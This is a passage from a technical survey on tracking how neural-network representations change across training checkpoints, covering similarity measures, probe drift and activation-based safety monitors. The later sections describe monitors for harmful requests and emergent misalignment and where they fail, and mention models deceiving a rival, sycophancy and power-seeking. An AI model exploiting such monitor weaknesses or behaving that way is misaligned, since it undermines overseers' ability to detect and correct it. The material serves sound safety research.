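Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave dictionaries lower priority in 2025. The title of a progress update listed by Kramár, a member of the team, announced negative results on practical tasks and "Deprioritising SAE Research". That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with testable results. Dictionaries were not abandoned, since Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

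Anthropic made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also stresses practical needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their answers reveals less, and the company needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved. Some of its monitors are now based on methods that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

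Work on dictionaries continues on a smaller scale. In June 2026 Anthropic published preliminary results on autoencoders trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn instead of activations from single tokens.

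## What counts as a change in a representation

Checkpoints are hard to compare because dictionaries are unstable and because it is often unclear what a claim of change means. "Fine-tuning shifted the model's representation of honesty" could mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the others: the feature's direction turned, the feature now responds to different texts, or later layers now use it differently.

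### Six changes in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores features A and B along (1, 0) and (0, 1). A text in which both features have the value 1 gives the activation vector (1, 1). We read A by taking the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 0), and we use this same "frozen" readout at later checkpoints. The table shows the results for the same text after six different changes.

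| Change | New activation vector | Cosine similarity of A's old and new directions | Frozen reading of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The whole space turns by 90 degrees | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| B turns from 90 to 60 degrees | (1.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Every activation vector moves by (0.6, 0) | (1.6, 1) | 1 | 1.6 |
| A doubles in strength | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| A stops responding to this text | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
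| Later layers use A differently | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The cosine similarity reflects only the rotation of the whole space, which need not affect behaviour. A neuron in the next layer that used to read A with the weights (1, 0) can now read it with (0, 1), which gives 1 as before. The frozen readout still uses the old weights, so it returns minus the value of B. The network can therefore compute exactly what it did before, even though the cosine similarity is 0 and the frozen readout no longer works.

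Turning B causes a false alarm about A. A's direction and values have not changed, but the frozen readout now picks up half of B's activity, so a text with B and no A gives 0.5 instead of 0. Someone who tracked only this reading would conclude that A had begun to respond to texts about B. Retraining the probe can also falsely suggest that A has turned, because the readout that recovers A exactly is now (1, −0.58), 30 degrees from the old one. A difference in means from balanced groups of texts would still give (1, 0).

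However, A's capacity has fallen from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because B now overlaps with it. If later layers still read A along (1, 0), they also pick up half of B's activation, and the network may start to treat texts about B as texts about A. Whether the alarm is false therefore depends on whether the claim is about the feature or the network's behaviour.

When every activation vector moves by (0.6, 0), a detector that reports A above a threshold of 0.5 reports it on every text. Subtracting each checkpoint's average vector removes the shift, but it can also hide an important change such as steering, which adds a constant vector along A. The average can also move because A is active on more texts. If A has the value 1 when active and goes from being active on 10 per cent of texts to 30 per cent, the average moves by (0.2, 0), just as it would if every text's vector moved by that amount.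 Comparing readings text by text distinguishes the two cases.

On a fixed set of texts, a direction's frequency can rise only if it becomes active on texts where it was inactive before. If the texts differ, for example because each checkpoint generated its own, the frequency can rise with no change in the network's representations. A direction might also switch from responding to texts about cats to responding to equally common texts about dogs, while keeping its angle, strength and frequency. Since a feature here is a property of the input, the same direction then represents a different feature.

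Measuring this layer's activation vectors cannot reveal that later layers use a feature differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports evidence of something close to such a change after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Probes trained on the base model still worked on the post-trained model at text positions, wherever the researchers could test this, but they worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Newly trained probes could still detect the information there, though in four of six model families they did so less well than before on at least one collection of texts.

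### Has the feature failed, or its reader?

A network that learns a second task often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) ask in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* whether, in each case, the network has lost the feature or only the ability to read it. In their toy model, the network's output is the dot product r · h, where h is the usual sum of feature vectors and r is the reader for one task.

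A feature can lose capacity because its direction overlaps more with others or because its vector shrinks, which is called fading. With B at 60 degrees to A, halving A's vector lowers A's capacity from 0.8 to 0.5. If B were perpendicular to A, halving A's vector would leave its capacity at 1. The reader r can fail even when A is as readable as ever. If A turns or changes length and r stays fixed, r · w gives the wrong value, and realigning r corrects it.

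Later layers can sometimes undo a loss of capacity. For example, the readout (1, −0.58) recovers A exactly at a capacity of 0.8. Masip and colleagues hold that later layers cannot do this, which is too strong as a general rule. Their claim is true of a linear reader when the interfering features leave no direction free of interference, as happens when a layer has many more features than dimensions. Even then, a nonlinear reader may do better if the features are rare.

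The toy model also shows how training on a second task damages a feature. If y is the correct answer, r the new task's reader and η the step size, feature *i* moves on average by

Δwᵢ = −η × [Σⱼ (r · wⱼ) × average(fᵢfⱼ) − average(y fᵢ)] × r.

The bracket compares what the reader currently gets on inputs where feature *i* is active with what it should get. Suppose that A is the only active feature, with vector (1, 0) and a constant value of 1, and that the new task's correct answer is always 0. If we hold the new reader fixed at (0.6, 0.8), it gets 0.6 from A. With η = 0.1, the first step moves A's vector to (0.964, −0.048). Training stops at (0.64, −0.48), where the new reader gets 0. A's vector is now 20 per cent shorter and has turned by 37 degrees, so the first task's reader gets 0.64 instead of 1.

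If A had been inactive during the second task, the bracket would have been zero and A would not have moved, unless weight decay shrank it. A second new reader, perpendicular to the first and also with a target of 0, would have pushed A to zero. In experiments with known features, Masip and colleagues likewise found that more readers led to more forgetting.

In a 20-dimensional version of this network, they varied how far the tasks shared features and whether they used them for the same purpose. When tasks used the same features in the same way, scores from the old probes fell by 21 per cent as training continued, because the feature vectors had grown about 44 per cent longer and the probes gave values that were too large. Newly trained probes did almost as well as before. When tasks used the same features for opposite purposes, scores fell by 16 per cent even with new probes, although the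 features' capacities had risen. Capacity is a single number per feature, so it does not show which other features interfere or whether their contributions cancel.

This account is harder to apply to a network whose features are unknown. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another, and followed its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on all five checkpoints. The vectors most important for earlier tasks mostly faded, and overlap grew little. They then built classifiers for the old tasks from the current feature vectors. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, which suggests that the features for those tasks had failed, not only the classifiers that read them. But the vectors are estimates, and a newly trained probe might have recovered more. Overlap seemed to matter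 more when all the classes shared one classifier.

### Comparing whole layers

We can compare whole layers without a list of features. We run the same inputs through both checkpoints and make each activation vector a row of a matrix, X for the old checkpoint and Y for the new one. We then subtract each column's average from its entries. For a matrix M, let |M| be the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

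Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|).

One can also compute CKA by listing the dot products between the representations of all pairs of inputs at each checkpoint and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is therefore high when inputs that are close together at one checkpoint are also close together at the other.

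Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives *m* correlations in all. The score is their average,

(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m.

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings X as close as possible to Y. The remaining distance is

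min |Y − XR|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY),

where the singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. If we first scale X and Y so that |X| = |Y| = 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2.

For two independent features of equal variance, the formulas give the following scores for the six changes:

| Change | CKA | Average canonical correlation | Procrustes distance |
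|---|---|---|---|
| The whole space turns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B turns from 90 to 60 degrees | 0.89 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Every activation vector moves equally | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A doubles in strength | 0.86 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A responds to an unrelated set of inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Later layers use A differently | 1 | 1 | 0 |

CCA, CKA and the scaled Procrustes distance are unaffected by rotations and shifts of the mean, so they don't register a change when the whole space has only rotated. CKA and the scaled Procrustes distance are also unaffected by uniform scaling. CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including those that bring two features closer together or stretch one of them. None of the three measures shows which feature has changed.

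Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared the layers of small image classifiers during training with their final state. They first dropped low-variance directions, keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then applied CCA. Layers near the input settled first, with an exception at the very top. In a separate experiment that supports this finding, they stopped updating the lower layers partway through training, and the networks needed less computation without becoming less accurate.

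Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures on ten copies of an image classifier, each trained from a different random start. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while the variants of CCA did so between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent of the time. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA to study which layers change when a network learns a second task, and traced forgetting mainly to the deeper layers. By 2025, CKA had become the de facto standard for such comparisons, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment* (2025).

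### Where the scores mislead

CCA becomes useless when there are too few inputs. With 2,000 texts and 2,048 dimensions, weighted sums of the columns can generally reproduce any pattern across the texts, so every correlation is 1 even for unrelated networks. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any measure that stays the same under all invertible linear transformations.

CKA has the opposite weakness, because it depends almost entirely on the directions with the most variance. Suppose a layer varies along two perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The second direction could carry a feature such as honesty. If training erases it, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995, while the scaled Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.01 and the average canonical correlation drops from 1 to 0.5.

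Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same ordering in BERT. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the directions that capture the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once a score exceeded the usual difference between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of a sentence had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Procrustes detected the change at about 85 per cent, and a weighted version of CCA at about 55 per cent.

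One problem with weighted CCA is that it rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations as further apart than the seventh layer of one model was from any other layer of that model. The Procrustes distance tracked differences in performance slightly better than the other two measures when averaged over the language tests of Ding and colleagues. None of the measures tracked these differences well on the hardest tests, which compared networks trained with different random seeds.

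CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a classifier's activation vectors for 10,000 images and moved all the vectors from one class further from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier correctly classified more than 90 per cent of both the original and the altered vectors. Moving a single image's vector far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

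Davari and colleagues trained a network so that a chart of the CKA scores between its layers formed a picture of a Christmas tree, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. This manipulation was deliberate, but outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced the widely reported similarity between late layers in large image networks to a few dominant images.

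### The same features in different arrangements

Superposition adds a further difficulty. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that two networks can represent identical features and still score as dissimilar. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, CKA is approximately

Σ gᵢⱼ g′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ gᵢⱼ² × Σ g′ᵢⱼ²) over all i and j,

where gᵢⱼ is the dot product of feature directions *i* and *j* in one network and g′ᵢⱼ is the same dot product in the other. CKA thus compares the overlaps between features, whatever the features are.

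For example, two networks can each store the same four features in two dimensions. One places "cat" opposite "car" and "happy" opposite "French", and the other places "cat" opposite "happy" and "car" opposite "French". If the features are rare, a ReLU readout recovers all four equally well in both networks. In each network, the squared dot products between feature directions add up to 8, four from the features with themselves and four from the two opposite pairs. The two networks pair the features differently, so only the first four terms match, and CKA is 4/8 = 0.5.

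Two four-dimensional networks that each give four features their own dimension, but have only three features in common, have a CKA of 3/4. They therefore score as more similar than the pair with identical features. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 1,000 features per network.

If two networks represent the same *n* features in *m* dimensions but arrange them randomly and independently, their CKA is roughly *m*/*n* when *n* is much larger than *m*. With ten times as many features as dimensions, it would be only about 0.1. Linear regression from one network's activation vectors to the other's also understates their similarity, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows that matching neurons one by one does too. For example, if a neuron in one network mixes three independent features equally and each neuron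 in the other responds to one, the best possible correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations removes much of the error, at least in artificial data. Liu and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the true features, and the regression score stayed near 1 as long as the layer was wide enough for recovery. Autoencoders given only the activation vectors scored somewhat lower, but still much higher than a direct comparison of activations. In two families of trained image models, DINO and CLIP, one model's latents also usually predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. This is weaker evidence for superposition, because the latents were trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's.

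Two checkpoints of one training run are a milder case, since they usually begin with similar arrangements of features. But features in the toy networks sometimes swapped places suddenly during training. If "car" and "happy" swapped places in the example, CKA would drop from 1 to 0.5 even though the network hadn't gained or lost a feature.

### Controls for a claim of change

A comparison should use the same inputs, formatting and token positions at both checkpoints. Otherwise a feature may look stronger only because more of the texts contain it.

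A direction fitted to a limited number of texts contains errors, so two estimates can differ even if the network has not changed. To find out how much, we can split the texts in half, fit the direction on each half and compare the results within each checkpoint. Suppose the two halves agree with a cosine similarity of 0.8 at the old checkpoint and 0.9 at the new one. If the errors are independent and perpendicular to the true direction, the true similarity between checkpoints is approximately

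observed similarity / √(0.8 × 0.9).

An observed 0.72 then implies about 0.85, so the direction has turned by about 32 degrees instead of 44. The observed value should come from comparing one half of the texts at the old checkpoint with the other half at the new one. If both estimates use the same texts, they share some errors and look too similar. For a comparison between dictionaries, the equivalent control is to train several dictionaries on each checkpoint.

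Two random directions in *m* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√m in size, which is 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. A similarity of 0.3 is then far above chance, even though the directions are 73 degrees apart. Real activation vectors often vary mostly in a small part of the space, which would raise the chance level to 0.14 if they effectively used only 50 dimensions. Shuffling the labels of the texts many times and fitting a direction each time gives a safer estimate of the chance level.

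Ding and colleagues compared networks trained from different random seeds, which shows how much a score varies between training runs by chance. For fine-tuning, one can repeat the run with another seed, and fine-tune on unrelated data to see whether any further training would have had the same effect. Changing the seed can also substantially change a network's behaviour. Among 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, accuracy on one test ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. If two networks were pretrained from different random starts, cosine similarities between their directions mean little unless one first aligns the two spaces.

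A probe's score can change because the network changed or because the probe did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared a frozen truth probe with probes refitted for different wordings of a model's instructions. The researchers fitted the probes on trials with an ally and scored them on trials with a rival, whom the model might deceive. For one wording, both probes scored 1.000 on new trials with the ally, but with the rival the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. On a different task, however, refitted probes reached 1.000 while some frozen directions fell to 0.282. Because neither method is always better, it is best to report both scores and investigate further when they disagree.

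Aligning the two checkpoints before applying the old probe can help explain such a disagreement. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) did this with a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to pairs of activation vectors without labels. The map restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, so the change involved more than a rotation of the whole space.

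None of these controls shows that a change in the activations altered what the model does. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest drops in CKA in the later layers of four fine-tuned models, but those layers are not necessarily responsible for the new behaviour. One causal test is to apply steering or ablation at both checkpoints, with random directions as the usual control. Another is to insert activation vectors from one checkpoint into the other and check whether the behaviour transfers too. *Represented but misread* reports a test of this kind on two models. In both, the positions after the text carried the difference from layer 14 onward.

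## Following a named concept through training

A named concept such as honesty is easier to follow than an unlabelled feature, because the same labelled texts can define it at every checkpoint. Researchers can then test separately whether the concept's direction has moved, whether the network's activations still contain information about the concept, and whether the network still uses that information.

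### The procedure

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, matched as closely as possible in length, topic and wording. Set some aside for testing, and choose a layer and a token position.
2. Run the texts through every checkpoint and save the activation vectors.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the difference in means. Repeat this on two separate halves of the texts to measure the sampling error.
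4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the old and new directions, and compare their lengths.
5. Apply the old checkpoint's probe, with its old threshold, to the new activation vectors for the test texts.
6. Train a new probe at the new checkpoint and score it on the same test texts.
7. Steer along the direction at both checkpoints, with random directions of the same length as a control.

Researchers usually score the probes by AUROC, the same ranking score that *AxBench* used for detection, where guessing gives 0.5.

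Measuring the cosine similarity cannot replace testing the old probe, because the old probe can still separate the two groups of texts well after the direction has changed a lot. Suppose the groups' scores are normally distributed, with averages 10 standard deviations apart along the new direction and the same spread in every direction. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.45, the groups are still 4.5 standard deviations apart along the old one, and its AUROC is above 0.999. At a similarity of 0.17, the AUROC is still 0.89.

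Taken together, the results narrow down what happened:

| Old probe | New probe | Steering | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | No important change on these texts | Other kinds of text |
| Ranks texts well, but its threshold is wrong | Works | Works | The scores have shifted or changed in scale | Reset the threshold |
| Fails | Works | Works along the new direction | The information remains, but the direction, its neighbours or the whole space moved | Align the checkpoints and retry the old probe |
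| Fails | Fails | Fails | No linear readout works at this layer and position | A nonlinear probe, other layers and other positions |
| Works | Works | No longer works | Later layers use the direction differently or rely on another one | Ablation, and other steering strengths |
| Works | Fails | Works along the old direction | The new probe learned a shortcut or had too few examples | More varied training texts |

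### Old probes and new ones

Fine-tuning a model often makes existing probes less accurate, but training new ones usually restores the accuracy. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2 per cent. In 42 cases where Duan also trained new probes, the new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss.

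Fine-tuning damaged the probes for some concepts more than others. Performance dropped sharply in 57 per cent of cases for probes of personal information, but in only 8 per cent for probes of unsafe requests, even though some of the fine-tuning trained models to refuse such requests. Training a model to behave differently therefore does not necessarily change the direction that represents the related concept.

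In a further test, Duan aligned old and new activation vectors without labels, and this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But random rotations and deliberately mismatched pairs of activation vectors made the probes worse, so the alignment had captured a real correspondence between the old and new activations.

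How long a probe remains accurate varies widely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the performance of old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe from step 200,000 of pretraining still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. That probe predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, which may depend on very general signals. The design of the probe also matters, since the AUROC of a different type of probe in the same study fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

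A probe that still ranks texts well can fail in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that training a new probe after an update changed the AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. A small shift in the scores can cause this. If a threshold gives 1 per cent false alarms and every score rises by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4 per cent, while the AUROC stays the same.

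Some results fall between two rows of the table. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for the task of one name. They followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code. The original probe's accuracy at identifying the right task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of new probes trained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The new probes thus recovered about half of the loss. The model may have lost the rest of the information, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

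The same researchers show why failed steering should be examined further. At several checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they took the questions the model got wrong and steered it towards another answer. In one version they supplied the correct answer as the target, and in another the probe's output determined it.

| Training step | Errors | Fixed with the correct target | Fixed with the probe's target | Fixed with a random direction |
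|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

The two interventions are identical whenever the probe picks the correct answer, so the whole gap between 239 and 56 at step 8,000 comes from cases where it picked a wrong one. Someone who had tried only the probe's targets at that step might have mistakenly concluded that the model barely used these directions. At step 1,000, even the correct target hardly helped. The researchers chose a different layer at each checkpoint, so the difference between the checkpoints may not come from training alone.

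### Why two measurements of drift disagree

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how far reinforcement learning moves a concept's direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The concept was whether a prompt calls for reasoning or for recalling a fact, and its direction was the difference in means between 200 prompts of each kind. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training averaged 0.453 across the 28 layers. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15 and partly recovered later. The weights of separately trained probes gave nearly the same average, 0.445. New probes still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly after training.

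Nabi did not test the old direction on the new activation vectors, so the study does not show whether an old probe would have failed. It is also unclear which concept the direction represents. A classifier given only the words each prompt contained, without their order, reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may largely separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, followed 1,000 visual concepts in Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text. They used LoRA and PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, to train it to answer questions about images. After 200 steps, the directions of the concepts they plotted had moved by a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.018 to 0.033 at layer 27, and by less at earlier layers. In a second experiment, they trained a text model with GRPO on school mathematics problems and followed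 18 concepts, such as addition and minutes. These moved by less than 0.000007 on average at every layer.

| | Nabi | Tang and colleagues, images | Tang and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training | GRPO, length unknown | PPO with LoRA, 200 steps | GRPO, 750 steps |
| Direction | Difference in means | Average of examples with the concept | Average of examples with the concept |
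| Cosine similarity | 0.45 on average | 0.967 to 0.982 at layer 27 | Above 0.99999 on average |
| Angle | 63 degrees | 11 to 15 degrees | About 0.2 degrees |

Much of the gap could come from how the direction was extracted. Tang and colleagues scaled each activation vector to length 1 and averaged the vectors of examples that contain the concept, without subtracting the average for examples that lack it. Their direction therefore includes whatever all the inputs have in common. Suppose every activation vector contains a shared part of length 10, and the concept adds a perpendicular part of length 1. If training turns the concept's part by 90 degrees, the average moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). These vectors have a cosine similarity of 100/101, a distance of about 0.01. The difference in means between examples with and without the concept moves from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), which have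 a cosine similarity of 0.

A single rotation could produce both main numbers. If the concept's part is 22 per cent as long as the shared part, and only the concept's part turns until its cosine similarity with its original direction is 0.453, the average of the positive examples moves by a cosine distance of about 0.025. That is close to the largest average movement that Tang and colleagues report for the image model.

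Their own validation suggests that the shared part is large. They drew a region around each concept's direction and checked which images fell inside it. In the language part of Qwen2-VL, half the images tested contained the concept, and only 50.7 per cent of the images inside the region did. The region, and probably the direction at its centre, mostly reflected what images have in common.

The extraction method explains at most part of the difference, because the activation vectors also moved much further in Nabi's comparison. For the same prompt, their cosine similarity before and after training averaged 0.76 across layers and fell to 0.49 at the last layer. These vectors include the shared part too. Averages over many examples move less than individual vectors, but that alone is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

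The choice of reinforcement-learning method does not explain the difference either, since both the largest and the smallest movement in the table followed GRPO with rewards based on the same collection of mathematics problems. The amount of training is a more plausible cause. Nabi used a checkpoint that someone else had trained for an unknown number of steps at an unknown learning rate, whereas the image model received 200 steps of LoRA training. Model size and the choice of concepts also differ, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

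Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the similarity of 0.453. Nabi used the same 400 prompts at both checkpoints, so errors in the two directions would tend to match, which would raise the similarity. The probe weights are less certain than the difference in means, because many directions can separate two groups perfectly. Even within the original model, the probe weights and the difference in means had a similarity of only about 0.75 near layer 15.

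For the image model, noise accounts for more of the movement, but not all of it. When Tang and colleagues estimated a concept's direction from two separate sets of images at a single checkpoint, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.018 with 25 images in each set and 0.004 with 100. With their usual 50 images, the expected difference is about 0.009, and the measured drift was two to four times that. Computing both kinds of direction on both pairs of checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

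### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A direction can keep its angle while the groups on either side of it move closer together. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured this with the ratio

distance between the group averages after training / distance before training.

A ratio below 1 means training has compressed the concept. The experiments used four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics or programming either by imitating worked solutions or by GRPO with rewards for answers a program could check. The seven concepts included refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and power-seeking.

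Supervised fine-tuning compressed several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left the distances nearly unchanged. The unchanged distances are compatible with the rotation that Nabi found, because two group averages can stay equally far apart while the line between them changes direction. Behaviour also changed more after supervised fine-tuning. Across 60 combinations of model and benchmark, scores moved by an average of 5.0 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5 after reinforcement learning.

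For all seven concepts, the change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. These correlations don't establish that the link is specific to each concept. If supervised fine-tuning changes both activations and behaviour more than reinforcement learning does, almost any measure of change will correlate with behaviour across the two methods. Repeating the analysis with unrelated concepts would test whether the link is specific.

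The comparison also doesn't separate the training method from the amount of training. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning ran for 351 steps and reinforcement learning for 150, with a learning rate four times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Each combination of model, method and task had only one run. Elcock and colleagues got cleaner evidence by repeating the supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. In one model, strengthening the penalty raised the ratio for refusal from 0.87 to 0.92. Across two models, the strongest penalty halved the average change in behaviour. Staying close to the original outputs may therefore protect these concepts under any training method. But the penalty also limits improvements, so a preserved representation is not necessarily a better one.

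### Monitoring fine-tuning with fixed directions

One can keep the original directions fixed and measure how far the activation vectors move along them, instead of estimating a new direction at every checkpoint. Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) apply this method to character traits. The vector for a trait such as "evil" comes from contrasting responses that show the trait with responses that do not. Movement along the vector during fine-tuning indicates that the model's character may be shifting. Chen et al. used these vectors to monitor, predict and reduce such shifts.

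*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), sycophancy and confidence. The aim was to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, without questioning the model at every checkpoint.

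For each trait, they wrote five instructions that asked the original model to show it and five that asked for the opposite, and combined each with 30 questions. The difference in means between the two groups, scaled to length 1, gave the trait direction d. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 prompts that did not mention the traits and calculated

change = (average vector now − average vector at the start) · d / length of the average vector at the start.

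If the starting average has length 100 and moves by 5 against the harmlessness direction, the change is −0.05. For each language model, a separate statistical model then used the seven changes to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent. To train these predictors, the researchers first had to measure misalignment in 48 fine-tuning runs.

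The researchers tested the monitor on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three fine-tuning datasets that it had not seen. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were above the 6 per cent limit. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms, all five in runs that later crossed the limit. Using seven directions for traits such as humour and formality instead missed 37 per cent of the checkpoints above the limit, and using random directions missed 44 per cent. A single persona vector for "evil" missed only 3.7 per cent but raised false alarms on 25.5 per cent of the remaining checkpoints. The persona vector test used the researchers' own adaptation of Chen and colleagues' method, so it is not a full test of the original.

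The monitor gave little early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for identifying, with little compute, which checkpoints need a proper behavioural test.

A monitor like this might only detect that a model has changed a lot. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In the Llama model, the sensible answers caused 72 per cent as much movement as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 per cent as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. The pattern across the seven directions therefore contains information beyond the total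 movement.

The individual numbers are harder to interpret. The directions overlap, and no trait belonged to the best set of three for all four models. The average on neutral prompts can fall along the honesty direction while the feature keeps its direction and meaning, so such a fall does not show that the model represents honesty differently. The monitor detects a pattern that accompanies misalignment in runs like those used to train it.

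The monitor is less accurate on other kinds of training run. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. It missed all of them on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when used without new training data, and 16 per cent after the researchers retrained the predictor on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and retraining the predictor did not make it reliable.

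## Following unlabelled features through pretraining

Labelled texts only help researchers follow features that someone has already named. To follow unnamed features, researchers train dictionaries on activation vectors from several checkpoints. They then need a rule for matching latents across checkpoints.

### The matching problem

A latent's number has no meaning outside its own dictionary. If we train one sparse autoencoder on the checkpoint from step 1,000 and another on the one from step 2,000, latent 700 might respond to French text in the first and to closing brackets in the second. We could pair latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity, but this fails if the directions have turned, which is one of the things we want to measure. We could also pair latents that are active on the same texts. But dictionaries are unstable, so some latents would lack a partner even if the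 network had not changed.

SAE-Track and crosscoders both link the dictionaries during training, so the latents don't have to be matched afterwards. The two methods link them differently, so they differ in what counts as the same feature.

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

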